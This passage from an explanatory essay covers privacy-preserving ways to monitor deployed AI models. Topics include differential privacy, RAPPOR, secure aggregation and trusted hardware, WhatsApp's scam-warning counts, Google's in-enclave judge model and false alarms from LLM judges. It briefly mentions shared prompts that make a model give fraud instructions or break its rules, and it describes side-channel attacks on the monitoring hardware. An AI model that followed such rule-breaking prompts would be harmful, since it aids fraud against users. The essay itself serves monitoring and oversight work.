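|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 3.5 billion | 8.8 million |
| 1 | 73% | 830 million | 2.1 million |
| 2 | 88% | 160 million | 410,000 |
| 4 | 98% | 17 million | 43,000 |

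At ε = 4, a large fleet is enough to detect even the rare failure. But an insurer who thought it 50% likely that Anna's phone had the failure could become 98% sure after seeing her answer.

Randomized response therefore works for common failures that a phone can recognize by itself. It could show that a model has started refusing far more requests after an update, or that people now dismiss most of its suggested replies. It works less well for failures concentrated in a small group. If 1% of participants use a certain language, detecting a 0.2-point shift among them takes about 200 million participants in total, and each phone must send its language with its answer.

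Rare and serious harms mostly can't be detected this way. Roughly 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations that contained explicit signs of suicidal planning. If phones could recognize such conversations and their owners resembled ChatGPT's users, 3.7 million answers at ε = 1 would be enough to detect that the conversations occur. But if the model responded harmfully to one in a hundred of those people, or 15 users in a million, detecting the harmful responses would take about 37 billion phones, more than four for every person alive. The developer could ask only the phones on which such a conversation took place, but then answering at all would reveal that it had.

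Deliberate misuse is harder still, since it is probably rare and the people responsible can decline to take part.

### Several kinds of failure at once

A developer usually wants to know how a model failed as well as whether it did. Asking ten separate questions at ε = 1 each would bring each user's total privacy loss to ε = 10. If each phone falls into only one of ten categories, such as "no failure," "refused a harmless request" or "answered in the wrong language," it can answer a single question instead. The phone writes a row of ten bits, with a 1 for its own category and 0 for the others, and then flips each bit with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). The exponent is ε/2 because changing category changes two bits, and each accounts for half of the total privacy loss.

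At ε = 1, each bit flips about 38% of the time. The error for each category is about 1.98/√n, twice that of a plain yes-or-no question, so the developer needs about four times as many phones for the same accuracy. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes a version in which each phone sends only some of the bits, chosen at random. Each phone then sends less data, but the error rises again because fewer phones report on each category.

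Ding and colleagues also show how to estimate an average. Each phone counts its refusals for the day, up to a set maximum, and sends a single bit. The probability that this bit is 1 rises linearly with the count. At ε = 1, it is 27% for no refusals and 73% for the maximum. With a million phones and a maximum of 20, the developer learns the average number of refusals per phone to within about 0.02. Microsoft used these methods in Windows 10 to collect app usage statistics from millions of devices.

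### Finding strings that nobody listed

Somebody has to define the possible answers to all of these questions beforehand. Google had trouble doing this when malicious software was changing the homepages of people who used its Chrome browser. Google wanted to know which sites the software was promoting, but could not list every suspect site in advance.

Its solution, RAPPOR, has each browser run the homepage's address through two hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn any text into a number. Each number picks one position in a row of 128 bits. The browser sets those two bits to 1, randomizes the whole row and sends it to Google. Google counts how often each bit arrives as a 1 and corrects for the noise. It can then test any candidate address by checking whether the two bits that address would set are 1 more often than chance would explain. Two addresses may share bits, so Google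 divides the browsers into 32 groups with different hash functions, which makes the addresses unlikely to overlap in every group.

The list of candidates to look for can be drawn up after the reports are collected. If Google learns of a new malicious site in June, it can search the reports from May for that site without collecting new ones. A developer could do the same with a newly discovered phrase that makes a model break its rules, if the phones had already been reporting phrases of that kind.

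Google used about 14 million daily reports to identify 31 unexpected homepage domains, though not all of them were necessarily malicious. A domain had to appear in roughly 14,000 of the reports, or 0.1%, to be detectable. Erlingsson and colleagues call that threshold optimistic. Under their stricter general rule, at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), finding a string that makes up 1% of reports takes a million reports, one at 0.1% takes 100 million, and one at 0.01% takes 10 billion. That 10 billion is about twelve times the 830 million needed for a yes-or-no question, because searching through many strings requires a higher threshold to avoid false alarms and because RAPPOR's bits are noisier.

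A follow-up paper, *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015), dealt with collecting strings without a list of candidates. Apple built its own version to find new words for its keyboard. There are 52^10 possible ten-letter strings of upper- and lowercase letters, far too many to test one by one. So the phone sends a noisy version of the whole word and a noisy version of a short fragment. The fragment carries a small tag computed from the whole word. If someone types "Despacito," the phone might send the fragment "sp" with the tag 97. Apple's server finds the most popular fragments, joins those with matching tags into candidate words, and then checks the candidates against the reports of whole words.

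Besides slang and celebrity names, the method found "lov," "th" and "kno." People trying to type the last letter of a word were accidentally tapping the leftmost suggestion above the keyboard, which contains the text typed so far, and this added a space instead of the letter. Apple discovered this problem without anyone defining or reporting it, but only because many people made the same slip, which left the same short string on their phones. A language model's mistakes rarely repeat so exactly. For example, two summaries that reverse the meaning of a message may have no words in common.

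Apple also uses noisy reports for something closer to monitoring failures. Its Safari browser detects when a website uses too much energy or memory and reports the site's domain with noise at ε = 4. Using a list of 250,000 domains, Apple found that the sites commonly responsible included video, shopping and news sites. A phone can measure energy use directly, but it has no comparable way to measure harmful advice.

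### What Apple learns about its AI features

In April 2025, Apple announced that it was applying these methods to Apple Intelligence, its collection of AI features. Until then, Apple had little to learn from except the feedback and error data that users chose to send, as heise online's *Faulty Apple Intelligence* points out.

Apple started with Genmoji, which draws a custom emoji from a written description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat." It randomly polls participating phones about whether they have seen a particular fragment of a description. A phone may return the true answer or a random one, which can be a different fragment or no match. Apple sets the amount of noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that Apple planned to extend differential privacy to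 image generation, Writing Tools and other features in iOS 18.5.

"Hundreds" could mean very different shares of users. By the yes-or-no formula at ε = 1, a term would stand out if about 290 of 10,000 polled phones (2.9%) had seen it. If 10 million phones were polled, about 9,100 (0.09%) would need to have seen it. Apple's announcement gives neither ε nor the number of phones, so an outsider cannot work out how common a description has to be before Apple notices it.

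Polling about fragments doesn't work for whole emails, which are long and almost never identical. For these, Apple uses a language model to write a large set of synthetic messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30, without looking at anyone's mail. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic, language and length, so that similar messages have similar lists. It sends these embeddings to a small number of participating devices. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails, selects the closest synthetic ones, and reports its selection with noise added. Apple learns which synthetic messages were selected most often overall, but receives no email text. If the tennis message is selected often, Apple can write variants about soccer or another sport and poll again.

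Apple ends up with artificial emails that resemble what people commonly receive, and uses them to train and test features such as email summaries. These emails can help find failures indirectly. For example, if many people get emails that reschedule an appointment twice, Apple can generate a thousand such emails and check whether its model gives the right date in its summaries.

But this system shows what people commonly ask for or receive, not whether the model's answers were harmful. The phone reports only a fragment of a request or the nearest synthetic email, so two phones can send identical signals when one produced a good summary and the other turned a negative biopsy result into a positive one. Apple also promises that unique or rare prompts will not be discovered. This protects someone with an unusual illness, but it also protects a few dozen people sharing a prompt that gets the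 model to give instructions for fraud.

### When the same phone answers every day

The privacy calculations so far cover one answer per phone. Monitoring needs weekly or daily answers, and if each answer gets fresh noise, the noise averages out over time. Suppose a phone has the same failure every day because its owner keeps asking the same kind of medical question. At ε = 1, it will report yes on about 22 days out of 30, compared with about 8 for a phone without the failure. Anyone who can link a month of answers to one phone can nearly always tell which kind it is. The ε values of the separate answers also add up, so a year of daily answers has a total ε of 365.

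As a remedy, the phone can draw its noisy answer once, store it and send the same one every time, a technique called memoization. Repeated answers then reveal nothing new as long as the true answer stays the same. RAPPOR stores a noisy row of bits this way, but also adds fresh noise to each report because an unchanging row could be used to track the browser.

Memoization works better for a value that rarely changes, such as a homepage, than for whether a failure occurred each day. The phone would have to store one answer for days with a failure and another for days without. At ε = 1, the two answers differ on about 61% of phones, and without a second layer of noise, the server would receive a different answer from those phones whenever the truth changed. Ding and colleagues point out that a switch shows only that the value changed, not what it was before or after. But if failures are rare,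 the server's operator could guess that they happened on the days with the less common answer. Counts that vary slightly from day to day cause a similar problem, which Ding and colleagues reduce by rounding them at random before the phone looks up its stored answer.

For a large fleet, the simpler solution is to ask each phone less often. If 200 million phones participate and a question needs 2 million answers, the developer can ask a different 2 million phones each day. Each phone answers about four times a year, for a total ε of about 4. Two million answers a day are enough to notice a bad update. For the failure that affects 1 user in 10,000, the developer could instead pool five days of answers from all 200 million phones, if the failure rate stayed stable, but that single question would add 5 to each phone's total ε.

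A privacy budget is a limit on this running total. *Differential privacy, part 3*, an examination of Google's and Apple's systems by the digital-rights group Access Now, found 135 statistics in Chrome's public code that used RAPPOR. For 107 of them, a single report had an ε of 2.04, and repeated reports of the same value could never total more than 4.39. The other 28 had a permanent limit of 7.78. These limits are less strict than they look because each covers only one statistic. For example, Chrome on Android reported a site's address when it displayed a certain banner and again when the user dismissed it, so two budgets covered a single visit. Statistics on how often a model's suggestions appear and how often people reject them would overlap in the same way.

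### The dispute over Apple's ε

Apple introduced local differential privacy in 2016 without publishing its ε values. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) reports the values that Tang, Korolova and colleagues found by reverse-engineering the software on a Mac. Each item sent used an ε of 1 or 2, which researchers would consider ordinary, but the settings allowed a total of 16 a day across the four uses Apple had announced. One of these did not yet seem to work on the Mac, so the maximum there was 6 in practice, compared with 14 on iPhones. The allowance was renewed daily, unused amounts carried over, and there was no lifetime limit. Tang and colleagues praised Apple's safeguards against tampering, but argued that users could not make an informed choice about a privacy loss that Apple had not disclosed.

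Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* later gave ε = 4 for both emoji, with one report a day, and keyboard suggestions, with up to two. Emoji reports alone could therefore add up to a total ε of 1,460 in a year. In the same document, Apple acknowledges that many observations of one user could in theory reveal something about that person. In *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, Apple defends its values as consistent with those proposed in research. It also describes protections that ε does not measure: reports carry no device identifiers, the server immediately discards IP addresses and any link between records, and Apple never combines data from different uses.

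Access Now accepted that these measures make it nearly impossible in practice for Apple's employees to learn much about any one person. It still objected that Apple was advertising differential privacy while the privacy loss, measured by ε, had no limit.

Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, tested how much repeated reports could reveal if someone linked them. They simulated 150,000 people who each reported one emoji a day, with noise added at Apple's ε of 4, and tried to infer which of six skin tones each person used most. The attacker knew roughly how popular each emoji was. The guesses were right 29% of the time after a week and 64% after six months, compared with 17% by chance. Each guess also had a confidence score, and after 90 days the 5% of guesses with the highest scores were all correct. The people most at risk used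 skin-toned emoji often and nearly always picked the same tone. By analogy, someone who constantly asks a model about one illness would be easier to identify from noisy topic reports than someone who asks about many topics.

The attack fails if Apple discards every link between reports, as it says it does. But Gadotti and colleagues reply that a company that could be trusted to do this would hardly need the noise, because it could collect the true answers and delete the identifiers. Local differential privacy is supposed to protect people even from a company that breaks its promises. With a daily report at ε = 4, the noise protects the phone's owner well for the first few days, but after some months the owner is relying mainly on the company's promise to discard the links.

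## How can failures be counted accurately without exposing anyone?

If 100,000 phones each randomize their answer to a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, the estimated number of failures has a standard deviation of about 300 phones. That is too much error to detect a failure that occurred on 10 of them. Adding noise once, to the true total, reduces the standard deviation to 1.4 phones.

To compute that total without showing anyone the individual answers, engineers can shuffle the answers, encrypt them so that only their sum is readable, or add them up inside sealed hardware.

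### Adding noise once

The noise on a total usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|).

Small noise values are the most likely, and the probability falls by the same factor with each step away from zero. If Anna's phone changes its answer from no to yes, the true total rises by 1, so the probability curve for the published total also shifts by 1. This shift changes the curve's height at any point by at most a factor of e^ε, the limit set by differential privacy.

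The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, however many phones take part.

A developer who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 in 740 can act on any published count above 5.9. If 10 phones are affected, noise would push the count below 5.9 less than 1% of the time. A 95% chance of detecting a failure that affects 1 user in 10,000 requires about 120,000 phones with central noise, compared with about 2 billion with local noise. For harmful replies that reach 15 users in a million, central noise would require about 800,000 phones instead of tens of billions, provided that the phones can recognize such replies.

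The noise must be larger if one phone can change the total by more than 1. If a phone may report up to 20 refusals a day, the standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 rises from 1.4 to 28. Systems therefore cap how much each phone can contribute.

### Mixing and masking the answers

A shuffler is a server, run by someone other than the developer, that collects messages from many phones, removes whatever identifies the senders and passes the messages on in random order. Each phone can then send a false answer far less often and still protect its user's privacy, because its answer is mixed in with everyone else's.

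With 100,000 phones and ε = 1, each phone needs to send a false answer with a probability of only 1 in 2,000. This requires a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the definition. Loosely speaking, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and here it is below one in a million. About 50 phones send false answers, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is real. The standard deviation is about 7 phones, which is some 40 times better than with local noise but still too large to detect 10 failures reliably. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best shuffling protocols match the central error for sums, but not for harder problems.

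The shuffler must not cooperate with the developer. If it revealed which answer came from Anna's phone, an insurer's confidence that her phone had the failure could rise from 50% to 99.95%.

In the older version of secure aggregation, phones work in pairs. Anna's and Ben's phones agree on a random number, say 738. Anna's phone adds it to her answer, and Ben's phone subtracts it from his. Each result looks random by itself, but the 738 cancels when the server adds the results together.

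If Ben's phone loses its connection before sending, the 738 doesn't cancel. The phones therefore have to give each other backup pieces of their secrets and stay online to help with the repair. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) calculates that if 10 phones check in per second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the first may have gone offline by then. Another approach splits each answer into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers. The developer then needs a second organization that will not collude with it and can afford to process everyone's data.

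Secure aggregation doesn't make the sum safe to publish. If 100,000 phones each report an answer, anyone who knows 99,999 of the answers can subtract them from the exact total and find the last one. The protocol therefore has to add noise before anyone sees the result, for example by having each phone contribute a small part of the noise.

### Sealed hardware

Phones can also encrypt their true answers and send them to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off part of a server's processor that even the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A program inside the TEE adds up the answers, applies the noise and releases only the result.

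Before sending anything, a phone checks which program will receive it. The receiving computer's processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key unique to the chip. This proof is called attestation. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log, where a company can add entries but never change or delete them. If the company swapped in a program that saved individual answers, it would have to publish that program's fingerprint, where outsiders could find it, or phones would not send their data.

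Google uses this method in Gboard, its Android keyboard, to find common words missing from the dictionary. A separate program, also in a TEE, holds the decryption keys and releases them only for the processing steps that the phone approved when it uploaded its data (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*). The program also stops Google from running the same analysis repeatedly to average out the noise.

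Google's previous method added noise to the data on each phone. It guaranteed only ε = 10 per phone per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. It took weeks and often failed to find new words in languages with few users. With TEEs, Google reached ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) per phone per week and found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Adding the noise to the total instead of to each phone's data allowed both stronger privacy and better results.

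Meta built a similar system called PAPAYA. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (2024) describes it as a fix for the inaccurate results, inflexible queries and poor scaling of earlier systems. Meta later used PAPAYA as the basis for measuring a new safety feature in WhatsApp.

### How WhatsApp counts scam warnings

In August 2026, WhatsApp began testing Scam Alert, a small model that runs on the phone and checks messages from people outside the user's contacts for signs of fraud. WABetaInfo reports that only some Android beta testers could enable it and that it is off by default. When the model flags a possible scam, the user sees a warning and can block the sender, report the chat, mark it as trusted or carry on.

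Meta, which owns WhatsApp, collects figures on how many warnings the model showed and how many times users responded by trusting the sender or by blocking and reporting them. The app stores these events separately from its other data.

At a random time when the phone is idle, the app requests a list of current measurements from the server. The request goes through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and it forwards the request under its own address to the server, which can read it. An anonymous credential proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing which one.

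Each measurement has an ε, a δ and a minimum number of contributors. The phone compares these with limits built into the app and takes part only if the protection is strong enough and taking part would not exceed the phone's daily limits. It then turns Tuesday's events into totals: two warnings, one block and one trusted sender.

The phone then requests attestation, checks the program's fingerprint against a log kept by a third party, and sends the encrypted totals through the relay. A first TEE confirms that the privacy settings match those the phone accepted and passes the totals on in batches. A second TEE adds them to running totals and discards the individual values. Periodically, the second TEE drops any result with too few contributors, adds noise to the rest and releases them to WhatsApp. It limits the number of releases so that the total privacy loss stays within a fixed budget.

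Meta's announcement doesn't include values for ε, δ or the minimum group size. Meta also says its servers receive no indication that the model detected a scam unless the user reports it. This seems to conflict with the warning counts, since every warning adds to a total that leaves the phone. Meta's claim can be true only if a TEE doesn't count as one of its servers.

Meta says that the counts show whether the feature is catching real scams, but they show this only in part, because a scam that the model misses produces no warning and isn't counted. Suppose 10,000 scam messages reach the participating phones in a week, and the model flags 7,000 of them along with 3,000 harmless messages. Scammers then change their wording, and the model catches only 5,000, so the number of warnings falls from 10,000 to 8,000. The number would also fall to about 8,000 if the model still caught 70% of scams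 but scammers sent 29% fewer messages. WhatsApp can learn about missed scams only from people who notice and report them.

User responses give a rough idea of how many warnings are false. But someone who believes the scammer may mark the chat as trusted, which looks the same in the totals as a correct response to a false alarm. WhatsApp can check some of these cases because users who trust a chat can also agree to share the last five messages they received. Neither the responses nor the shared messages help count scams that triggered no warning.

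### Comparing two versions of a model

WhatsApp also needs to know whether a new model is better than the old one. Normally a company would choose which users get each version, but that would let it send a specially made model to one person. With Scam Alert, each phone downloads the list of available versions and uses a random number it generates to pick its own group. Every version must appear in a public log before any phone receives it. Test groups must have a minimum size, and Meta can enlarge them after publishing them but cannot shrink them.

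Assigning phones to the old or new model at random partly makes up for not knowing how many scams each model misses. Suppose each model runs on 20,000 phones for a week, and users block and report a sender after a warning on 400 phones with the old model and 480 with the new one. Both groups should have received about the same number of scams. If users respond to warnings the same way in both groups and rarely block harmless senders, the new model probably catches about 20% more scams.

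The difference of 80 phones has a standard deviation of about 30 from chance alone, and central noise at ε = 1 barely increases it. Local noise would raise the standard deviation to about 190, which is too large for the improvement to be detected.

WhatsApp still wouldn't know how many scams either model misses. An improvement from catching 5% of scams to 6% would look the same in these figures as one from 50% to 60%.

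### Google's one-message protocol

Scam Alert relies on TEEs to keep individual totals secret. In May 2026, Google announced a design for Android SafetyCore that encrypts the phones' values so that even the program inside the TEE can't read them.

Each phone sends a single message. In a simplified example, numbers wrap around at 1,000, as hours on a clock do at 12. Anna's phone has a 1 to report, Ben's a 0 and Carla's a 1. Each phone picks a random key (412, 857 and 300), adds it to its value and sends the result (413, 857 and 301). The server adds these results and gets 571 after wrapping around. It then subtracts the sum of the keys, which wraps around to 569, and gets 2, the correct count. The server needs only the sum of the keys and never sees any individual key.

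Each phone also encrypts its key for a small committee of other phones. The server can add the encrypted keys without decrypting them, and the committee members jointly decrypt only the sum. Gascón and Raykova write that the decrypted result already includes the noise for differential privacy, and that a phone serves on a committee only occasionally. Phones that only contribute data can go offline after sending their message. The real protocol uses lattice-based cryptography, in which recovering a key means solving a geometric problem that cryptographers believe is extremely hard.

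According to *Willow*, which Gascón and Raykova co-wrote, a protocol of this kind is secure only if a majority of the committee is honest and refuses to collude with the server. In tests with a committee of 100, each phone uploaded less than 500 kilobytes and the server spent about 0.4 seconds computing per phone, even when each phone contributed 100,000 numbers, far more than a failure count needs.

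A dishonest server could try to add Anna's message to the total 1,000 times. If her answer was yes, the total would jump by 1,000, which noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 could not hide. Committee members therefore also have to verify that no phone's message appears more than once. In Willow, this work grows in proportion to the number of phones. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of it with a short mathematical proof. For 8 million phones, the proof is smaller than 60 kilobytes and takes less than a second to check. The paper also identifies and closes a gap in Willow's security proof, which had not ruled out attacks that use messages derived from other people's encrypted messages.

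Google used to rely on TEEs alone to protect individual data in Gboard and, as Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes, in its Recorder app. Gascón and Raykova say the design changed because researchers regularly find new ways to get information out of TEEs and will probably keep doing so. In the SafetyCore design, an attacker who breaks into the TEE finds only encrypted values, and would also have to corrupt much of a committee to read one phone's answer. The TEE still proves to the phones that the server is running the published program. Google's announcement doesn't give ε or the committees' size, so outsiders can't work out from it how strong the protection is in practice.

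### What an insider could still find out

Many attacks on TEEs use side channels, which are clues a program gives off while running, such as how much memory it uses. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, all Google employees, looked for side channels in Google's system and showed how an insider could use two of them to get around differential privacy.

The length of the encrypted messages that servers send each other can reveal private information. Suppose the system counts which apps people use on which kind of phone. An insider fills one server's table with fake participants who all use Android, then lets in one real report from someone known to use Reddit. If that person also has an Android phone, the report falls into an existing row, and the encrypted table is 190 bytes long. If the person has an iPhone, the table needs a new row and grows to 217 bytes. The insider learns which phone it is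 without decrypting anything, and adding noise to the final result doesn't help because the leak happens earlier.

Google now adds random-length padding to these messages. In the other attack, the attacker watches for the moment when a table outgrows its memory and the program requests more. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues propose randomizing that moment. They list four other side channels as open research problems, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads its data.

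Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, found a similar leak in a program that Google had deployed to identify common items in data from many phones. They point out that Intel, AMD and ARM do not promise that their TEEs will prevent several kinds of side channel, which leaves the problem to software developers. *TDXRay* showed that a server's operator could infer what people had typed to a language model inside an Intel TEE by watching which parts of memory it used. Intel also left the problem to developers, replying in a security announcement, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the TEE can prevent this if they follow the company's guidance.

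Other attacks target the hardware. In October 2025, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. The equipment cost under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because its technology was never meant to withstand physical attacks. But the phone's owner wants protection from the company that runs the data center, and that company has physical access to the machines.

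An attack on attestation can be worse, because the phone's checks then pass when they should fail. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support the TEE technology that Gboard's system uses. Their attack needs only software and control of the server. With the secret, an operator can forge an attestation report for any version of the chip's security firmware, so an outdated, vulnerable machine can pass as an updated one. Even without such flaws, relying on attestation means trusting the chip's manufacturer to have built it correctly and not to help the operator cheat.

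The relay in WhatsApp's system makes such attacks less useful. An insider who has compromised one server cannot direct Anna's data to it, because only the relay can link her to her message. Zhang and colleagues agree that this works as long as the relay's operator doesn't cooperate with the attacker. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) notes that fake participants remain a problem even for purely cryptographic systems.

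How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the phones send. An attacker who defeated every protection in Scam Alert's TEE would find entries such as "two warnings, one block," with no name or address attached. Exposing these entries would be a small loss of privacy compared with leaking a conversation, so TEEs are a reasonable choice for simple counts.

### The company chooses what to count

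These protections don't ensure that a company measures something useful. Attestation can prove that WhatsApp's server adds up warnings and user responses as promised, but it can't make WhatsApp count missed scams or publish the totals. The phone checks only the privacy settings, so it would also accept a pointless measurement. However, outsiders can read the published code to see what the company counts and point out what is missing.

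The company also chooses how to divide the results. Meta describes totals across all users and separate results for test groups, but no breakdown by language. Suppose a million participants include 2,000 speakers of a minority language, and the model fails 3% of them each week but only 0.1% of everyone else. The overall rate would be about 0.106%, so the total would barely reflect the minority group's higher failure rate.

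### When small groups disappear

Even if counts are broken down by language, a minimum group size could hide these failures. If the system publishes a count only when at least 100 phones contribute to it, and only phones with a failure send anything, the 60 failures in the minority language would not be published. A failure that affects one in 10,000 of the 10 million participants who speak another language would be published as 1,000 cases, although it is 300 times less common.

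The table shows the lowest failure rate that can appear under such a rule.

| Participating speakers | Lowest visible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 0.001% |

At ε = 1, central noise would change the count of 60 failures to a number such as 59 or 62, which is accurate enough to act on. With local noise, the standard deviation for 2,000 phones would be about 43, so the failures would be hard to detect even without a minimum.

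A minimum count is needed when the possible groups can't be listed in advance, as with new words in Gboard. If a word appears in the results, someone must have typed it, so the system must hide words that may come from one person. At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, a minimum of a few dozen is enough. For a fixed list of languages, the system can publish a noisy count for every language, including those with no failures, so differential privacy requires no minimum. A company may still want one as an extra precaution, for example in case the noise is faulty.

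The developer can keep the minimum of 100 and still get data on the small language if every participating phone sends an answer, even when nothing went wrong. The minimum then applies to the 2,000 speakers who answered instead of the 60 who had a failure, and the developer learns that the failure rate is about 3%. Scam Alert doesn't seem to do this, since a phone first checks whether it has anything new to send.

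Waiting longer can also bring a small group's count above the minimum. If 60 new people experience the failure each week and the system keeps a running total, the count passes 100 in the second week. Combining several small languages reaches the minimum sooner, but if the model works well in the others, the combined failure rate may look normal. Testing a new model on a small share of phones makes the problem worse. If 1% of phones try it, only about 20 of the 2,000 speakers will be included, so a change that breaks the model for their language can pass the test and reach everyone.

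## Who decides that an output was harmful if nobody may read it?

To count reversed summaries, developers first need a label for each summary saying whether it reversed the meaning of the original text. A hosted service can have employees read a sample and settle the doubtful cases. When the text has to stay hidden, developers can get labels from what the user did next, from a small classifier on the phone, or from a larger judge model that processes the text inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) without exposing it to anyone.

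### What the user did next

A phone can count edits, dismissals, retries and blocks without understanding any text. These labels are easy to collect and reveal little about the content, but people take the same action for different reasons, so the labels don't reliably identify harmful outputs.

Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study how people use its Claude models, through a tool that shows only aggregated results. The Stanford group found that people usually adapt Claude's output instead of using it verbatim, and that friction in a conversation often leads to a better result. So a reply that the user edited may well have been useful. Early results from the Oxford group link user pushback to Claude refusing or disagreeing, and apparent satisfaction to Claude helping. A developer who counted pushback as failure would therefore penalize a model for refusing to help with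 fraud and reward one that helped.

Retries are just as ambiguous. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM...*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed how people make pictures with Google's Gemini. In conversations about viral trends, users started over with nearly the same prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. Presumably some disliked the first picture and others wanted a second one.

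Suppose users edit 30% of good replies and 50% of bad ones. If the share of bad replies doubles from 1% to 2%, the overall edit rate rises from 30.2% to 30.4%. A busy week before the holidays could easily hide that increase. Randomly assigning two versions of a model, as WhatsApp does, would cancel out the effect of the holidays but wouldn't reveal errors that users fail to notice.

### A classifier on the phone

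A classifier can check the text directly, as WhatsApp's Scam Alert does with incoming messages, so detection doesn't depend on the user noticing a problem. A similar program could check the answers of a model running on the phone without the text leaving the device.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google looked for an alternative. Small models limit the quality of the labels, and running a second model can slow the phone down. The checker may also have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it checks. A model that makes up a plausible dosage may well accept the same dosage when asked to review it.

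A phone can run checks that need little knowledge, such as recognizing a refusal or an answer in the wrong language, or asking the model the same question five times and recording whether the replies disagree. Checking whether medical advice was dangerous takes a much better judge.

### How Google's Recorder system works

Google has built a system that can run such a judge on a server. It uses the system in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech, labels the speakers and summarizes what they said. Google wanted to know what people record, such as reminders or business meetings, which ordinary usage counters can't measure.

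Only users who have enabled the "Improve for everyone" setting take part, and their phones send only some of their transcripts. The phone encrypts each transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the transcript and the privacy limits they must apply. As in Gboard, a key service in a TEE gives the decryption key only to those programs.

Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with about 4 billion parameters, runs inside another TEE and sorts transcripts by topic, one at a time. The program resets the model after each transcript so that nothing carries over to the next. A final step counts the transcripts in each topic, adds noise to the counts and releases them as a histogram. Google's published example uses ε = 1.

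Google Research describes this as a guarantee for each user, but Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. Both can be true if each phone sends only one upload in the period. If someone's phone sent five, the guarantee for that person would weaken to ε = 5. Google plans to group each user's uploads inside the TEE, which would remove the problem.

The access policy fixes how much noise the system adds but not the prompt, so Google can give the model a new prompt without updating the app. Even a prompt written to single out one person would produce only noisy totals. A developer who learned of a new kind of failure could therefore start counting it the next day. But the policy also limits how many results each upload may contribute to (one, in the paper's example), and the decryption keys expire, so the developer can't keep searching old transcripts.

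In a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon described the system's limits. Google's production workloads ran only on ordinary processors (CPUs), used Gemma 3 4B, and handled up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. Speed and memory were significant obstacles to larger workloads and to models with more than 20 billion parameters. Google wants to add Nvidia's H100 chips and its own TPUs, which run models much faster.

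Until it does, the judge in the TEE is no larger than the models that run on phones. Apple's bigger on-device model has 20 billion parameters, five times as many as Gemma 3 4B. In the audit of Apple's smaller model, Gemma 3 4B invented answers to about a quarter of the false-premise questions. Such a model can probably tell a meeting from a reminder, but it is a poor choice for checking medical facts.

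### What Google has shown so far

The histogram shows what people recorded, but not whether Recorder summarized any of it correctly. In October 2025, Google Research wrote that a judge model in the same kind of TEE could also rate the phone's summaries. Seven months later, Tandon still listed this as future work that faster hardware would make possible. The study of Gemini pictures, published in November 2026, used a hosted service and examined what people wanted, not how often the model failed.

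Summaries would be a good place to start because the judge can compare them with the transcript, whereas a translation of a pharmacist's instructions has no such reference. But the transcript can be wrong too. If the app drops the word "not" while transcribing, a summary that repeats the error will look faithful.

### A hundred harmful outputs in a million

Even a good judge has trouble with rare failures. These failures matter because a seemingly safe model can still produce harmful outputs once enough people use it, even if such outputs are very rare, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows.

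Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 90 outputs and wrongly flags 9,999, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, had this problem in practice. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the company's judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model disagreed with 94% of the flags, though it may have been wrong in some cases. On a set of synthetic test cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags were correct.

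The company ran most judges several times on the same output and flagged it only if every run found a failure. It also picked the best judge model for each failure type and rewrote many of the instructions, often telling the judge to pass anything that was a judgment call. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags were correct. The new judges also caught all 570 failures in a set of deliberately blatant examples, although some failure types had as few as 12 examples.

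A judge instructed to pass any output whose harm is debatable would miss many of the subtle biases that users also miss, because whether a piece of career advice contains a stereotype is often debatable. Whoever writes the instructions decides what counts as harm, and the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to count fewer outputs as harmful.

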